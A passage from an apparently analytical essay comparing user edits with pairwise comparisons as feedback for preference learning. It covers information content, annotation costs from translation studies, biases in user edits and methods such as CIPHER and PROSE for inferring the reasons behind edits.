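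One edit can thus reveal what would otherwise take several well-aimed comparisons, and nobody has to design them. If there are enough separate tastes to discover, an edit can also carry more than one bit, the most a single comparison can provide. If the user always acted on a preference and tossed a coin when indifferent, each taste would add 0.31 bits, so an edit that touched on four of them would exceed that limit. These figures are per edit, so they don't show whether edits provide more information than comparisons per hour of someone's time.

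A well-chosen comparison can still be as informative as an edit. Suppose the developer offers one email with the right date and the long apology, and another with the wrong date and no apology. The user's choice gives 0.172 bits of information about their two tastes, slightly more than the edit. It shows which fault bothers them more, which they don't reveal when they fix both.

### Hurried and careless people

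These figures assume that the user considered both changes. If the user has time for only one, both kinds of user will usually change the date, and the information the edit carries about brevity falls from 0.041 bits to 0.024. The comparison about the apology still carries 0.041 bits, because in it the date doesn't compete with the apology for the user's time.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found a similar effect with simulated people guiding a robot around a coloured grid. They calculated how much the robot would learn, on average, from the best available query of each type. Demonstrations were the most informative when people were reliable, as one would expect, because each demonstration is a choice among all possible routes. But comparisons were more informative when people were erratic, even though the simulated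 people were equally erratic in both tasks.

Ghosal and colleagues explain this with a toy example in which most of the options reveal little about what the person wants. Someone choosing carelessly from the whole set will often pick one of these, whereas a comparison can leave them out and offer only two revealing options. But when there are many possible preferences and only one pair to show, the robot will probably ask about something the person doesn't care about. If there is only one thing to find out, the comparison reveals more than a choice from the whole set, however reliably the person chooses. Ghosal and colleagues did not study corrections, but an editor also chooses from a large set that contains many unrevealing options, such as moving a comma.

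People may also be more reliable at one task than the other. In a small study, seven real users gave both comparisons and demonstrations, and their comparisons were nearly faultless. The researchers had deliberately made the demonstrations hard by having the robot slip. In the email example, if $\beta$ were 2 when the user compares and 1 when the user edits, the comparison about the apology would carry 0.129 bits, three times as much as the edit. Ghosal and colleagues also found that overestimating people's reliability does more harm than underestimating it, because the robot becomes confident in conclusions drawn from mistakes.

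*Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) tested two rules for choosing the next comparison, using simulated users in four environments. One rule picked the comparison with the highest mutual information. The other, called volume removal, was meant to pick the comparison that would rule out the most possible rewards. Applied literally, volume removal can favour showing the user two identical options, which nobody can sensibly choose between. Learning was faster with the mutual-information rule in every environment, partly because the simulated users gave fewer wrong answers early on.

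### Five queries and unlimited queries

How much information a comparison or correction carries also depends on how many came before it. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, using a grid of white and grey squares where the reward depends on one unknown weight for each colour. They assumed a person who never makes mistakes, so each piece of feedback rules out some pairs of weights, as with the robot and the rug. They call the remaining pairs the feasible region. A smaller region means less uncertainty about the weights.

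After five randomly chosen queries of each type, demonstrations left the smallest region, followed by comparisons, corrections and emergency stops, in which the person halts the robot. With unlimited queries, comparisons left the smallest region, followed by corrections, demonstrations and emergency stops.

A more detailed test used budgets from 1 to 20 queries, with 100 random draws at each. One demonstration left only a narrow region of possible weights. Comparisons left a much larger region at first, but it shrank steadily and was close to that of demonstrations by 15 to 20 queries. The region left by corrections nearly stopped shrinking while it was still large, because later corrections tended to repeat what earlier ones had shown. Comparisons never overtook demonstrations within 20 queries, and they lead only in the calculation for unlimited data.

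Comparisons did eventually narrow the reward down further than demonstrations in Jeon and colleagues' own simulation, which used larger grids with three features and chose each query to be as informative as possible. Over the ten rounds, the robot learned most from demonstrations at first, but those gains then levelled off.

Larian and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, comparisons constrain the reward more tightly than corrections do. They treat a correction as evidence that the corrected path is better than the robot's original path, which starts from the same place. Any such pair could also have been a comparison, so the set of all comparisons includes all the information that corrections provide. Comparisons can also involve paths with different starting points, which corrections never do. These extra pairs shrink the feasible region by ruling out more rewards.

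The result depends heavily on how a correction is interpreted. Larian and colleagues treat each correction as a single pair, the "merely better" reading of an edit, but treat a demonstration as at least as good as every alternative from the same start. This difference accounts for much of the gap between demonstrations and corrections at small budgets. If the person also considered and rejected other changes, each correction would rule out many more rewards. In the email example, reading the edit as a choice among four options gave more than three times as much information as reading it as a single pair of draft and edited text.

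The proof also allows comparisons between any two paths, and it shows a strict advantage over corrections only when there are at least two starting points. In text, a starting point corresponds most naturally to a request. Annotators normally compare two answers to the same request, and an edit answers the same request as its draft. If every pair has to share a request, comparisons and corrections can draw on the same pairs, and the strict advantage disappears. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect comparisons of ordinary chatbot answers to beat edits, even with unlimited data.

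Real comparisons also don't cover every pair. When Larian and colleagues chose queries at random in a grid with lava, comparisons taught the robot less than emergency stops did, because two random paths seldom differed in whether they touched the lava. People tend to hit the stop button just before the lava, which is the informative part of the path. When an algorithm selected the grids and the queries, comparisons and corrections both brought the average regret to zero across 50 layouts. But the algorithm had access to the true reward, which a developer choosing which emails to compare doesn't have.

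Larian and colleagues prove that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward uncertain if something that matters in other environments never varies in that one. For example, neither ten thousand edits to answers about cacti nor ten thousand comparisons between them would reveal anything about how someone feels about long apologies.

### Beyond the model's own answers

Two answers from the same model often have the same fault. If every draft of an email includes a long apology, comparing drafts won't show that the user dislikes it, but the user can show this by cutting the apology. Misra and colleagues point out that in ordinary preference data both answers come from the model, whereas in edit data only the draft does.

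An edit can therefore introduce an answer that the model would hardly ever have produced. Suppose the user replaces the apology with an offer to refund the delivery charge, which the model would write only once in a million attempts. If each comparison uses two fresh answers, a developer would need about 500,000 comparisons on average to see the refund once, whereas a single edit adds it to the data immediately. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* describes a similar limit in reinforcement learning, which teaches a model almost nothing about a task until some of its attempts succeed. According to the essay, developers deal with this by first training the model on text that resembles the behaviour they want.

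In their theory of learning from edits, Misra and colleagues assume that, whatever the draft, the user has at least some small probability $\gamma$ of turning it into the best possible answer. Together with their assumption about how often users would edit one text into another rather than the reverse, this implies that each round of editing shrinks the distance between the model's distribution of texts and the ideal one to at most $1-\gamma$ of what it was. If $\gamma$ is 0.1, ten rounds would leave at most 35% of the original distance. The first assumption is strong, because a user who doesn't know that cacti need sun, for example, has no chance of supplying the best answer.

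Developers can take the two answers in a comparison from different sources. If they use a second model or pay someone to write an answer, the comparison could include something the first model would never have written. But a person or model has to write that answer before the comparison, whereas an editor writes it while giving feedback.

Comparisons can reveal preferences that edits might miss, because the two answers can be very different. A developer can show someone a formal letter of apology and a two-line text message and learn which they would rather send. An editor who starts from the letter may shorten a paragraph and soften the opening without thinking of sending a text message instead.

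## What edits and comparisons cost

An edit usually carries more information than a comparison but takes longer to make, so a developer with a fixed budget must choose between a few edits and a larger number of comparisons. Most of the measurements come from translation, where researchers have timed people at work since around 1990.

### Correcting a sentence and marking its errors

The user study by Kreutzer and colleagues compared corrections with error markings, not with pairwise preferences. It is still a good starting point because the same ten people gave both kinds of feedback, and the researchers then trained a translation system on each. Each annotator corrected 100 sentences, marked errors in another 100, and chose either method for each of the last 100. They saw one sentence at a time and couldn't go back or use a dictionary. They each earned 100 euros and took between 2 and 4.5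 hours.

Correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking it. Annotators made 0.6 clicks and keystrokes per character when correcting and 0.03 when marking. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between annotators, talks and sentence lengths, correcting took 42 seconds longer per sentence. Combined with the fivefold ratio, this implies roughly 10 seconds to mark a sentence and 52 to correct it.

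Annotators agreed with one another more when correcting than when marking. They scored 0.54 for corrections and 0.20 for markings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. But these scores compare only the share of words each annotator changed or marked, so two people who each marked two words in a sentence would count as agreeing even if they marked different words. In *Prompting Large Language Models with Human Error Markings for Self-Correcting Machine Translation*, Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2024) had three professional translators mark errors in software texts. The translators' agreement was 0.31 on the share of words marked and 0.47 on which words were marked. The test used only 43 sentences, but it suggests that markings are a better guide to where the faults are than the 0.20 score implies.

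Kreutzer and colleagues' annotators left 26.2% of sentences untouched when marking errors, but only 0.29% (three sentences) when correcting them. Some of the difference arises because annotators had no way to mark a missing word. The researchers attribute much of the rest to over-editing, or changing text that was already acceptable. If a quarter of the sentences really needed no change, roughly a quarter of the correction time was wasted.

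When annotators could choose between correcting a sentence and marking its errors, they marked 61.9% of the sentences. Yet 60% of the annotators said afterwards that they generally preferred correcting, although marking was faster and therefore paid better per hour. The most common policy was to correct a sentence if words were missing or out of order, and to mark it if a word was wrong, to avoid having to find the right one.

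The researchers then trained a general-purpose translation system further on about 1,040 sentences of each kind. Corrections and markings both lowered its TER against reference translations from 58.6% to 57.4%. On METEOR, a score that also gives credit for synonyms, the system rose from 42.7 to 44.7 with corrections and to 44.2 with markings. To compare the two for the same amount of annotators' time, the researchers also trained the system on only a fifth of the corrections. This gave a TER of 57.9% and a METEOR score of 44.2, so markings did better on TER and equally well on METEOR. Randomly chosen markings also lowered the TER, to 58.1%, so some of the gain didn't depend on what the annotators had marked.

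Three bilingual raters also compared the trained systems with the original one. They preferred the system trained on corrections for 49.1% of translations and the original for 34.7%. For the system trained on markings, the figures were 43.0% and 36.4%.

When the researchers reduced each correction to a single score for the whole sentence, based on the share of words changed, the system learned just as much. This casts some doubt on the idea that corrections teach more because they carry more information. Using scores saved no money, because somebody still had to make each correction to produce the score.

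The paper concludes that markings required "several orders of magnitude less human annotation effort", but its figures don't support this. A factor of five in time is less than one order of magnitude, and a factor of twenty in clicks and keystrokes is a little more than one. The researchers also report that markings become more efficient once annotators have spent about 20,000 seconds, or 5.5 hours. But at 10 seconds each, all the markings took only about three hours, so this crossover seems to be extrapolated beyond the data.

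The design has weaknesses too. Everyone corrected first and marked second, so practice may have made marking faster, and tiredness may have made annotators mark less. The reference translations were written independently, so scoring against them penalises a system for learning good wording that differs from theirs. The researchers suspect that this hid some of the benefit of corrections. The drafts came from a small translation system of a now-obsolete kind. Current models make fewer and subtler mistakes, which probably take longer to find. Both tasks include finding the mistakes, so the fivefold difference may well be smaller today.

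### When a comparison is cheap

Comparisons can cost very little. In *The Efficacy of Human Post-Editing for Language Translation*, Green, Heer and Manning (2013) paid professional translators about 8.5 cents a word, or 1.90 dollars for an average sentence. They then paid online workers 4 cents to judge three pairs of the resulting translations, or about 1.3 cents a pair. Translating an average sentence therefore cost more than 140 times as much as judging a pair of translations.

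Most of that gap reflects who did the work. The judges were anonymous workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who didn't need to be translators because they could see an existing reference translation. The researchers had to spend some of the savings on quality control, collecting three judgments on every pair and including nonsense translations to catch workers who weren't reading.

People also find comparisons slightly easier than other judgments, though their comparisons aren't more reliable. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018), raters scored comparing two translations at 5.69 out of 10 for ease, and rating one translation on a five-point scale at 4.8. They struggled most with pairs that were similar, or similarly bad. Yet *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*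 (2020) reports an agreement score of 0.39 for comparisons and 0.51 for five-point ratings.

Long answers take much longer to compare. Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed three to five seconds to choose between two video clips, but annotators in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* took 419 seconds, or about seven minutes, to choose between two long answers to a difficult question about a document. Recording the choice takes only a moment, so they must have spent nearly all of that time reading and thinking about the two answers, whereas an editor has to read only one.

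### What a draft saves

A developer who wants good text for a model to imitate can have people edit drafts or write from scratch. Editing hasn't always been faster. Green and colleagues recount an experiment from 1989–90 in which post-editing, or correcting machine translations, was 7% faster than unaided translation on paper but 20% slower on a computer screen. Post-editing saved more time in later trials at software companies, with savings of 40–45% on a large job at Adobe and 74% on average at Autodesk.

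Their own experiment was more carefully controlled. They hired 48 translators to put 27 English sentences into Arabic, French or German, some from scratch and some starting from a Google Translate draft. Post-editing the draft was faster in all three languages, and judges also preferred the results. But individuals varied widely, and six of the 16 German translators were faster without the draft. In *Assessing Post-editing Effort in the English-Hindi Direction* (2021), professional translators who alternated between the two methods spent 63% less time and used 59% fewer keystrokes when post-editing. Raters found no discernible difference in quality.

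The largest of these experiments used language models. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) gave 300 professional translators short texts to translate from English, either unaided or with one of 13 models. The average time was 601 seconds unaided and 414 seconds with a model, or 31% less. The second figure includes some weak models, and each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model cut the time by a further 12.3%. The reduction per tenfold increase was 21.1% for translators who had been slow on an unaided test and 4.9% for fast ones. The translators could use the model however they liked, so these figures cover more than post-editing.

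*QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) found that neither of two kinds of error highlighting made editing systematically faster. The study involved 42 professional translators working from English into Italian or Dutch. Some saw highlights from an automatic error detector. Others saw highlights on the words that at least two of three earlier professionals had changed, which is about as good as highlighting could be. Two-thirds of the translators who had highlights were slower with them on biomedical texts, by up to a factor of two, while the same proportion were up to three times faster on social media posts. A translator's own speed mattered more than the highlights. Paying one person to mark errors so that another can correct them faster is therefore unlikely to save much.

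### Paying experts to edit model text

Prices for editing language model output are harder to find, but a few projects give enough detail to calculate them. For *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024), 18 trained creative writers edited paragraphs that averaged 205 words. They received 100 dollars for a batch of 25, which typically took three hours. Each paragraph therefore cost 4 dollars and took just over seven minutes, for about eight changes. The task also included sorting each change into a category and scoring the paragraph before and after. In a pilot study, eight writers took four to six minutes per paragraph to highlight problems and describe them in their own words.

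For *Beemo*, Artemova, Lucas and colleagues (2024) paid experienced editors an average of 20 dollars an hour to fix answers from ten models. The researchers recommended changing 20% to 40% of each answer, but the editors changed about 70% on average and said that rewriting a whole section could be more effective than repairing parts of it. Two lead editors also checked every submission by hand, which added to the cost of each edit.

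Editing can take more than one person. For *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at the chip company NVIDIA had three to five annotators comment on each draft and then gave the comments to a separate editor, so each edit involved four to six people. Early on, many editors ignored the comments and followed their own opinions. Their edits shortened the answers by 122 characters on average, whereas edits that followed the comments lengthened them by 33. Wang and colleagues suspect that the editors who ignored the comments found it easier to delete text than to write it. Some of the work had to be redone.

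Developers who don't time their editors could estimate editing time from the size of the edit. Devatine and Abraham (2024), in *Assessing Human Editing Effort on LLM-Generated Texts via Compression-Based Edit Distance*, tested this by timing four accounting experts as each edited the same 200 answers from a model. Editing time had a correlation of 0.42 with translation edit rate (TER) and 0.68 with edit distance counted in characters, so the two measures accounted for only 18% and 46% of the variation in time. Their own measure counts how many separate chunks it takes to build the edited text out of the draft, so moving a whole paragraph adds very little. Its correlation with editing time was 0.71, or 0.81 when it also allowed for text that the experts could paste from a reference answer.

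### The price of a usable pair

No experiment has measured edits and comparisons on the same texts in all the situations that matter, but the figures above allow a rough estimate. Suppose a developer wants pairs of texts in which one is known to be better, and pays both judges and editors 20 dollars an hour. A comparison produces a usable pair if the judge is right, which happens 84% of the time by the earlier estimate for Ouyang and colleagues' contractors. An edit produces one if the draft needed changing. We can assume this is true of 74% of short sentences, the share that Kreutzer and colleagues' annotators marked, and, for simplicity, of all longer drafts.

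The times come from three cases:

- **A 20-word sentence to translate.** At 240 words a minute, a judge needs 15 seconds to read the source and two translations, plus perhaps 5 to decide. A correction takes 52 seconds.
- **A 205-word paragraph.** Reading two of them takes 103 seconds, and deciding perhaps 20. An expert edit takes 432 seconds, as it did for the creative writers.
- **A long answer about a document.** The comparison takes 419 seconds. If 120 of those go on reading each answer, an editor, who reads only one, spends 299 seconds before changing anything. The creative writers spent about 50 seconds on each change once their reading time is subtracted, so four changes bring the total to 499.

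| Task | Seconds each | Share usable | Seconds per usable pair | Cost in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence, comparison | 20 | 84% | 24 | 0.13 |
| Sentence, correction | 52 | 74% | 70 | 0.39 |
| Paragraph, comparison | 123 | 84% | 146 | 0.81 |
| Paragraph, expert edit | 432 | 100% | 432 | 2.40 |
| Long answer, comparison | 419 | 84% | 499 | 2.77 |
| Long answer, edit with four changes | 499 | 100% | 499 | 2.77 |

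On these assumptions, a pair from an edit costs about three times as much as a pair from a comparison when the text is a sentence or a paragraph. For a long answer, the two cost the same if the answer needs four changes, and the edit is cheaper if it needs fewer. The edit also provides a text that the model can learn to imitate, which the comparison doesn't.

The result depends on how much checking the developer wants. If three judges compare each pair of short translations and the majority wins, the verdict is right 93% of the time, provided the judges err independently. But the time rises to 64 seconds per usable pair, nearly as long as a correction takes.

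The time needed to get an edit also depends on how good the drafts are. If only one paragraph in ten needs editing, reading the nine good ones adds about 460 seconds to each edit and more than doubles the time it takes. As models improve, each repair takes less time, but editors find fewer paragraphs to repair. Comparisons also become more difficult, because two good answers are harder to tell apart.

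### Edits that users make for themselves

Someone who edits a draft because they need the text costs the developer nothing, and knows better than any annotator what they wanted. Users can also provide comparisons, as when ChatGPT shows them two answers and asks which they prefer. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, note that these users are the best judges of answers to their own questions, but have no particular reason to choose carefully. This can be a serious problem. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* mentions feedback logs from an e-commerce translation system that were too noisy to learn from.

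Cai and Li address careless choices by taking the two answers from models of unequal strength and measuring how often each user picks the stronger model's answer. If fully attentive people prefer that answer 70% of the time, someone who pays attention half the time and otherwise picks at random will choose it 60% of the time. The developer can then discard the choices of users whose rate is close to 50%. Edits are probably less likely to be careless, since they take some effort and the user has to use the result.

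Free edits come only from people who cared enough to change the draft but weren't so dissatisfied that they gave up on it. Suppose 1,000 users receive an email draft with a long apology. Of these, 600 don't mind the apology and send the draft as it is. The other 400 dislike it, but 200 of them are in a hurry and send the draft anyway, 100 cut the apology, and 100 abandon the draft and write their own email. A developer who looks only at the edits will see 100 people who all cut the apology and may conclude that everyone dislikes it. A developer who treats every unedited draft as approved will find that 800 of the 900 drafts sent kept the apology, and conclude that only 11% of users object, when 40% do.

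The two mistakes are in opposite directions, and collecting more edits corrects neither. The biggest loss is the missing edits from people who gave up, because they may have had the strongest objections. If people are more likely to give up on bad drafts than on mediocre ones, the edits will also make the model's worst failures look rarer than they are.

Paid editing has a milder form of the same problem. Wang and colleagues excluded drafts that most annotators had called perfectly helpful or not helpful, reasoning that the first couldn't be meaningfully improved and the second needed a complete rewrite. Artemova and colleagues discarded drafts that their editors skipped because they needed no changes or too many. But a project with paid editors can record which drafts it left out and why. A developer who relies on users' own edits has to find this out separately, for example by showing a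 random sample of users the email with and without its apology and asking which they would rather send.

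## Working out the reason behind an edit

An edit shows what someone changed but not why, and a model that guesses the wrong reason will learn the wrong lesson. Suppose a company's writing assistant drafts this line for a customer:

> Your order will be a week late owing to Ms Okafor's ongoing medical treatment.

The employee who asked for the email deletes the last seven words and sends the rest.

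### Four reasons for one deletion

The employee may want shorter emails, or may dislike stiff phrases such as "owing to". They may think a colleague's health is private. Or they may know that Ms Okafor is actually on holiday. If the model infers that the employee likes short emails, it will leave out explanations that customers need. If the employee was only correcting an error, the model can't learn anything about their taste from the edit.

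The employee's next few edits could settle the matter. Suppose the next two drafts also explain a delay, and both explanations are true:

| Explanation in the draft | Wants shorter emails | Dislikes formality | Protects privacy | Was fixing an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "because Jo has flu" | Cuts it | Keeps it | Cuts it | Keeps it |
| "owing to inclement weather" | Cuts it | Rewords it | Keeps it | Keeps it |

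Each column has a different pair of responses, so these two drafts are enough to identify the employee's reason if they had only one of the four. Several reasons are harder to tell apart. Someone who wants short emails will cut every explanation, so their edits won't show whether they also dislike something else about the explanations. The developer also can't choose which drafts the employee will need, and it may be months before another colleague falls ill.

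People often edit a text for several reasons at once. *PePe* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2022) collected edits from people using an online translation system for their own purposes. In one example, the user corrected a mistranslated word and also replaced a word that was already fine with a synonym. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026) asked 81 people to edit drafts of personal texts, such as wedding vows and apologies, until they sounded like their own writing. The participants had supplied the details for each draft so that they could concentrate on style, but they still reported correcting facts in about 31% of the texts. One changed "Zoom" to "WhatsApp video call", which a system looking for stylistic preferences could easily misread as a matter of style. Participants' tastes also differed, with some cutting flowery phrases and others adding clichés.

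### Why a choice is harder to explain

The two answers in a comparison usually differ in more ways than a draft and its edited version do. Suppose one version of the delivery email is shorter, friendlier and better organised than the other, leaves out the medical treatment, offers a refund and uses the customer's first name. An employee who prefers it could have been swayed by one or more of these six differences, which makes 63 possible explanations. Counted the same way, the four possible reasons for the deletion give only 15.

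Researchers have tried to recover the reasons from large collections of comparisons. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) has a language model look at pairs of answers and propose principles that would explain people's choices. The method groups similar principles, keeps one from each group, tests them on the data and discards those that do badly. The model then tries to predict people's choices from the remaining list. Some proposed principles are very narrow. *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025) reports one that favoured whichever answer engaged with the user's interest in Sahawiq, a hot sauce.

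Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, tested this approach on three well-known collections of comparisons. A language model using the inferred principles predicted 64.5% of the choices it hadn't seen, and 65.5% after the researchers refined the principles. Guessing would get 50%, and no method could reach 100% because people disagree with one another. Different lists of principles predicted the choices about equally well, so a list's accuracy doesn't show that its principles were people's actual reasons. The predictions also depended on how the principles were combined. Having them vote on each pair gave the same answer as letting a language model weigh them only 73% of the time.

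### PRELUDE and CIPHER

Gao and colleagues tried to infer reasons from edits instead. Their framework, PRELUDE, assumes that a few words, such as "bullet points, brief", can describe the hidden preference behind a user's edits. The system has to work out this description from past edits and use it to write drafts that need less editing. The language model is not fine-tuned, because fine-tuning a separate copy for every user would be expensive and could invalidate the safety testing that the original had passed. Users can also read and correct a written description.

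CIPHER is their algorithm for doing this. For each new request, it goes through these steps:

1. It converts the request and any attached text into a list of numbers that represents their content, and finds the most similar past requests, usually five.
2. It retrieves the preference description stored with each of them and asks the language model to merge these into one.
3. It adds the merged description to the prompt, and the model writes a draft.
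4. The user edits the draft, and the edit distance in tokens counts as the cost.
5. If the cost is above a threshold, the model compares the two texts and writes a new description of the preference that best explains the edit. If the user changed little or nothing, CIPHER keeps the description it had just used.
6. It stores the description with the request, for use in later rounds.

The threshold is there because a model asked to explain an edit that never happened tends to conclude that the user has no preferences. But the threshold also makes CIPHER treat an unedited draft as a sign that its description was right, when the user may just have been in a hurry.

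Step 1 allows preferences to depend on the situation. The employee in the example might want explanations cut from emails to customers but not from emails to the warehouse. CIPHER can learn this if the two kinds of email look different enough. It relies on similarity to limit where each description is applied, and has no explicit step for determining how widely a preference should apply.

Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on two tasks, summarising documents and writing emails from notes, with 200 documents in each. The summary task drew on five sources and the email task on four, and each source had its own hidden preference. For example, summaries of Wikipedia pages had to be brief and use bullet points with a parallel structure, while news summaries had to be written as stories for young children. CIPHER wasn't given each document's source.

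GPT-4 played the user. It first decided whether a draft satisfied the hidden preference, and edited the draft only if it didn't. The researchers added this check because GPT-4 otherwise edited every draft, even those that were already fine.

They compared CIPHER with several alternatives. One learned nothing, and another inferred a single preference from the first few edits and applied it to everything afterwards. A third kept updating a single preference as more edits came in. Two more put similar past edits directly into the prompt, either on their own or with an instruction to work out the preference before writing. Finally, an "oracle" received the true preference each time, to show the best result that the model could reach. The table gives the total edit distance over 200 documents, using the better version of each method where there were two or more:

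| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One preference from early edits | 65,218 | 24,562 |
| One preference, updated continually | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Past edits in the prompt | 38,560 | 30,949 |
| Past edits plus reasoning | 40,747 | 24,292 |
| CIPHER | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| True preference given | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER reduced editing by about a third for summaries and by 73% for emails, where the average draft needed 42 token changes instead of 156. It processed less than half as much text as the methods that put whole edits in the prompt. For summaries, though, it closed only about 37% of the gap between learning nothing and knowing the true preference.

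For summaries, both methods that applied a single preference too widely caused more editing than learning nothing. A wrong rule can be worse than no rule because what suits children's news stories makes notes on a Wikipedia page worse.

The descriptions were only partly right. Gao and colleagues checked whether each one was closer to the true preference for its source than to those for the other sources. The version of CIPHER whose summaries needed the least editing passed this test 48% of the time, against 20% for random guessing. It quickly learned that Wikipedia summaries should have bullet points, but it also kept including bullet points in its descriptions for summaries of scientific papers, where the hidden preference was for something like a tweet.

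### From simulated users to real ones

Several conditions in the simulation may not hold for people. GPT-4 was given a written preference to follow, so that preference could be described in a few words. The preference for each source never changed. All the preferences concerned style and presentation, so CIPHER never had to distinguish a stylistic edit from the removal of something private or false, and making that distinction is the hardest part of explaining the Okafor deletion.

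Gao and colleagues ran two small checks with people. Seven evaluators preferred CIPHER's summaries to those of the best competing method in 73% of 15 pairs. Three others edited summaries to fit a preference the researchers gave them, and left 60% of CIPHER's summaries unedited, compared with 77% of those written with the true preference. People did not edit to their own tastes in either check. Misra and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on edits from the same simulated tasks, also leave a study with people to future work.

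In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) ran a simplified version of the experiment with both simulated users and real people. Each user edited summaries of Wikipedia articles for one audience, such as children watching television or busy managers. One method put the user's last five edits in the prompt, and another kept a running list of inferred preferences. With GPT-4o as the simulated user, both methods reduced editing after a single edit and then stopped improving.

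In a test with 30 people, the method that used past edits brought no significant improvement over the course of ten summaries. The method with the running list did bring a significant improvement, but its eight participants seemed mostly to be cutting sentences without rewriting anything. That method was also slower, and the researchers suspect that the more conscientious participants had dropped out. They conclude that neither method was worth the extra computation.

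The study is too limited to show that inferring preferences doesn't work. Each method had only 8 to 13 participants, the researchers excluded more than half of the people who finished, and neither method retrieved similar cases the way CIPHER does. The clearest result is that people edited differently from the users GPT-4o simulated. People's revisions for children averaged 88 tokens, while GPT-4o's averaged 157. GPT-4o also rewrote more thoroughly and in a more consistent style, which made its preferences easier to infer.

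The inferred preferences also tended to describe the edit without explaining it. The model correctly wrote that one user had "shortened the summary significantly" but gave no lengths, and later summaries were no shorter. The model seldom recorded what users had removed or why.

### Checking a preference against more evidence

CIPHER writes its description after seeing one edit and never tests it. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) adds two kinds of test in a method called PROSE. It learns from texts that users write themselves, because the researchers worried that a draft would influence the user. First, the model writes its own version using the current description, compares it with the user's and revises the description, repeating this up to five times. PROSE then splits the description into separate preferences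 and discards those that the user's earlier texts don't support. For the Okafor deletion, a similar test would mean checking whether the employee had also cut harmless explanations before concluding that they liked short emails.

GPT-4o again played the user, and language models scored the results. On a scale from 0 (knowing nothing about the user) to 100 (knowing their true preferences), CIPHER, adapted to learn from writing samples, scored 40 and PROSE scored 73. About two-thirds of that gain came from rewording the prompts. Checking preferences against earlier texts added less than two points, partly because the preferences it removed were usually harmless. Showing the model its own attempt beside the user's text, instead of the user's text alone, added about four points. This is modest evidence that having a draft to compare with helps a model infer what someone wants.

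Showing the model only the user's earlier texts scored 84, higher than either kind of written description. Combining those texts with PROSE's descriptions scored 88. *Explicit Style Extraction for Personalized Long-Form Text Generation* (Patel, Kini and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with texts by real people. Its method fills in a profile covering 28 aspects of a person's style, with quotations as evidence. Writing from the profile alone gave worse results in all 27 comparisons. When the model instead drafted from the person's samples and then revised the draft using the profile, it did better in 25 of 27 comparisons than a standard method that used only the samples.

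The profiles also show how a habit can be mistaken for a rule. One researcher's earlier abstracts happened to be impersonal, so the profile included advice against using the first person, but the researcher's next abstract used "we propose" and "we derive". Similarly, an employee who has never mentioned a colleague's illness in an email might have no objection to doing so. A written description is most useful as a summary that the user can correct, with the original texts or edits kept alongside it.

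Some systems try to avoid learning from one-off changes. *DoubleAgents* (2025) describes an assistant that plans outreach and drafts emails. Before learning from an edited email, it asks a language model whether the changes concern format or style, and learns nothing if they don't. This would stop it from drawing a stylistic lesson from an edit made because a statement about Ms Okafor was false. But it would also miss a wish to keep medical details private, because that concerns content too. *MindMemOS* (2026) describes a memory system for AI agents that aims to judge whether a correction should persist, so that it remembers useful corrections without turning a passing request into a permanent rule.

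Sometimes there may be too little evidence to guess the reason behind an edit. *Edit Recommendation* (2026) tested whether language models could predict the next change a user would ask for in a chat, and found that some requests were inherently hard to predict. It therefore trained a second model to decide when a prediction was good enough to show.

### Do people agree on what an edit was for?

Writing researchers have been classifying the purposes of revisions for decades, mostly by having one person read another's edits. Du, Raheja and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Iterative Revision from Human-Written Text*, labelled 4,018 edits to scientific abstracts, Wikipedia articles and news stories. The dataset is called IteraTeR. These were people's revisions of human writing, so they may differ from edits to a model's draft. The labels were distributed as follows:

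| Purpose | Share of edits |
|---|---|
| Clarity: more formal, concise or readable | 40% |
| Fluency: fixing grammar | 23% |
| Changing the meaning: adding or updating information | 22% |
| Coherence: better links between ideas | 10% |
| Style: tone, voice, emotion and personal preference | 3% |
| Other | 1% |

Annotators often disagreed about the reason for an edit. Agreement among trained crowd workers was 0.36, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Linguists then relabelled the edits without a majority label, and agreement rose to 0.50. At least one of the three annotators dissented on 64% of the edits finally labelled as clarity and 79% of those labelled as coherence. Annotators mostly confused clarity with coherence or style. The final labels may also be unreliable, because *Improving Iterative Text Revision by Learning Where to Edit* (2022) reports that many edits in the dataset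 had actually changed the meaning.

These figures measure only whether outsiders guess the same reason for an edit. Nobody asked the writers, so the figures don't show whether the guess is right. Three annotators might all label the Okafor deletion as an improvement in clarity when the employee was thinking about privacy.

Du and colleagues also trained a classifier to label edits automatically. It scored 0.80 out of 1 on fluency but only 0.13 on style, where it found just 7% of the edits. One cause was that the dataset contained only 128 style edits, because formal documents by several authors leave little room for personal style. Style edits are the ones a personal writing assistant most needs to recognise.

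The categories are also too broad for teaching a model. Under IteraTeR, removing a private fact and removing a false one would probably both count as "changing the meaning", although they call for different behaviour next time. *Making Revisions Understandable* (Lan, Zhang and Dragut, 2026), a survey of many such schemes, finds that they overlap but differ in detail and in how well they define their terms. The simplified scheme it uses as an example separates factual corrections from simplifications but has no category for privacy. IteraTeR and the survey's own definitions also assign a single purpose to each edit, so an annotator would have to choose if the employee had two.

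### Asking for the reason

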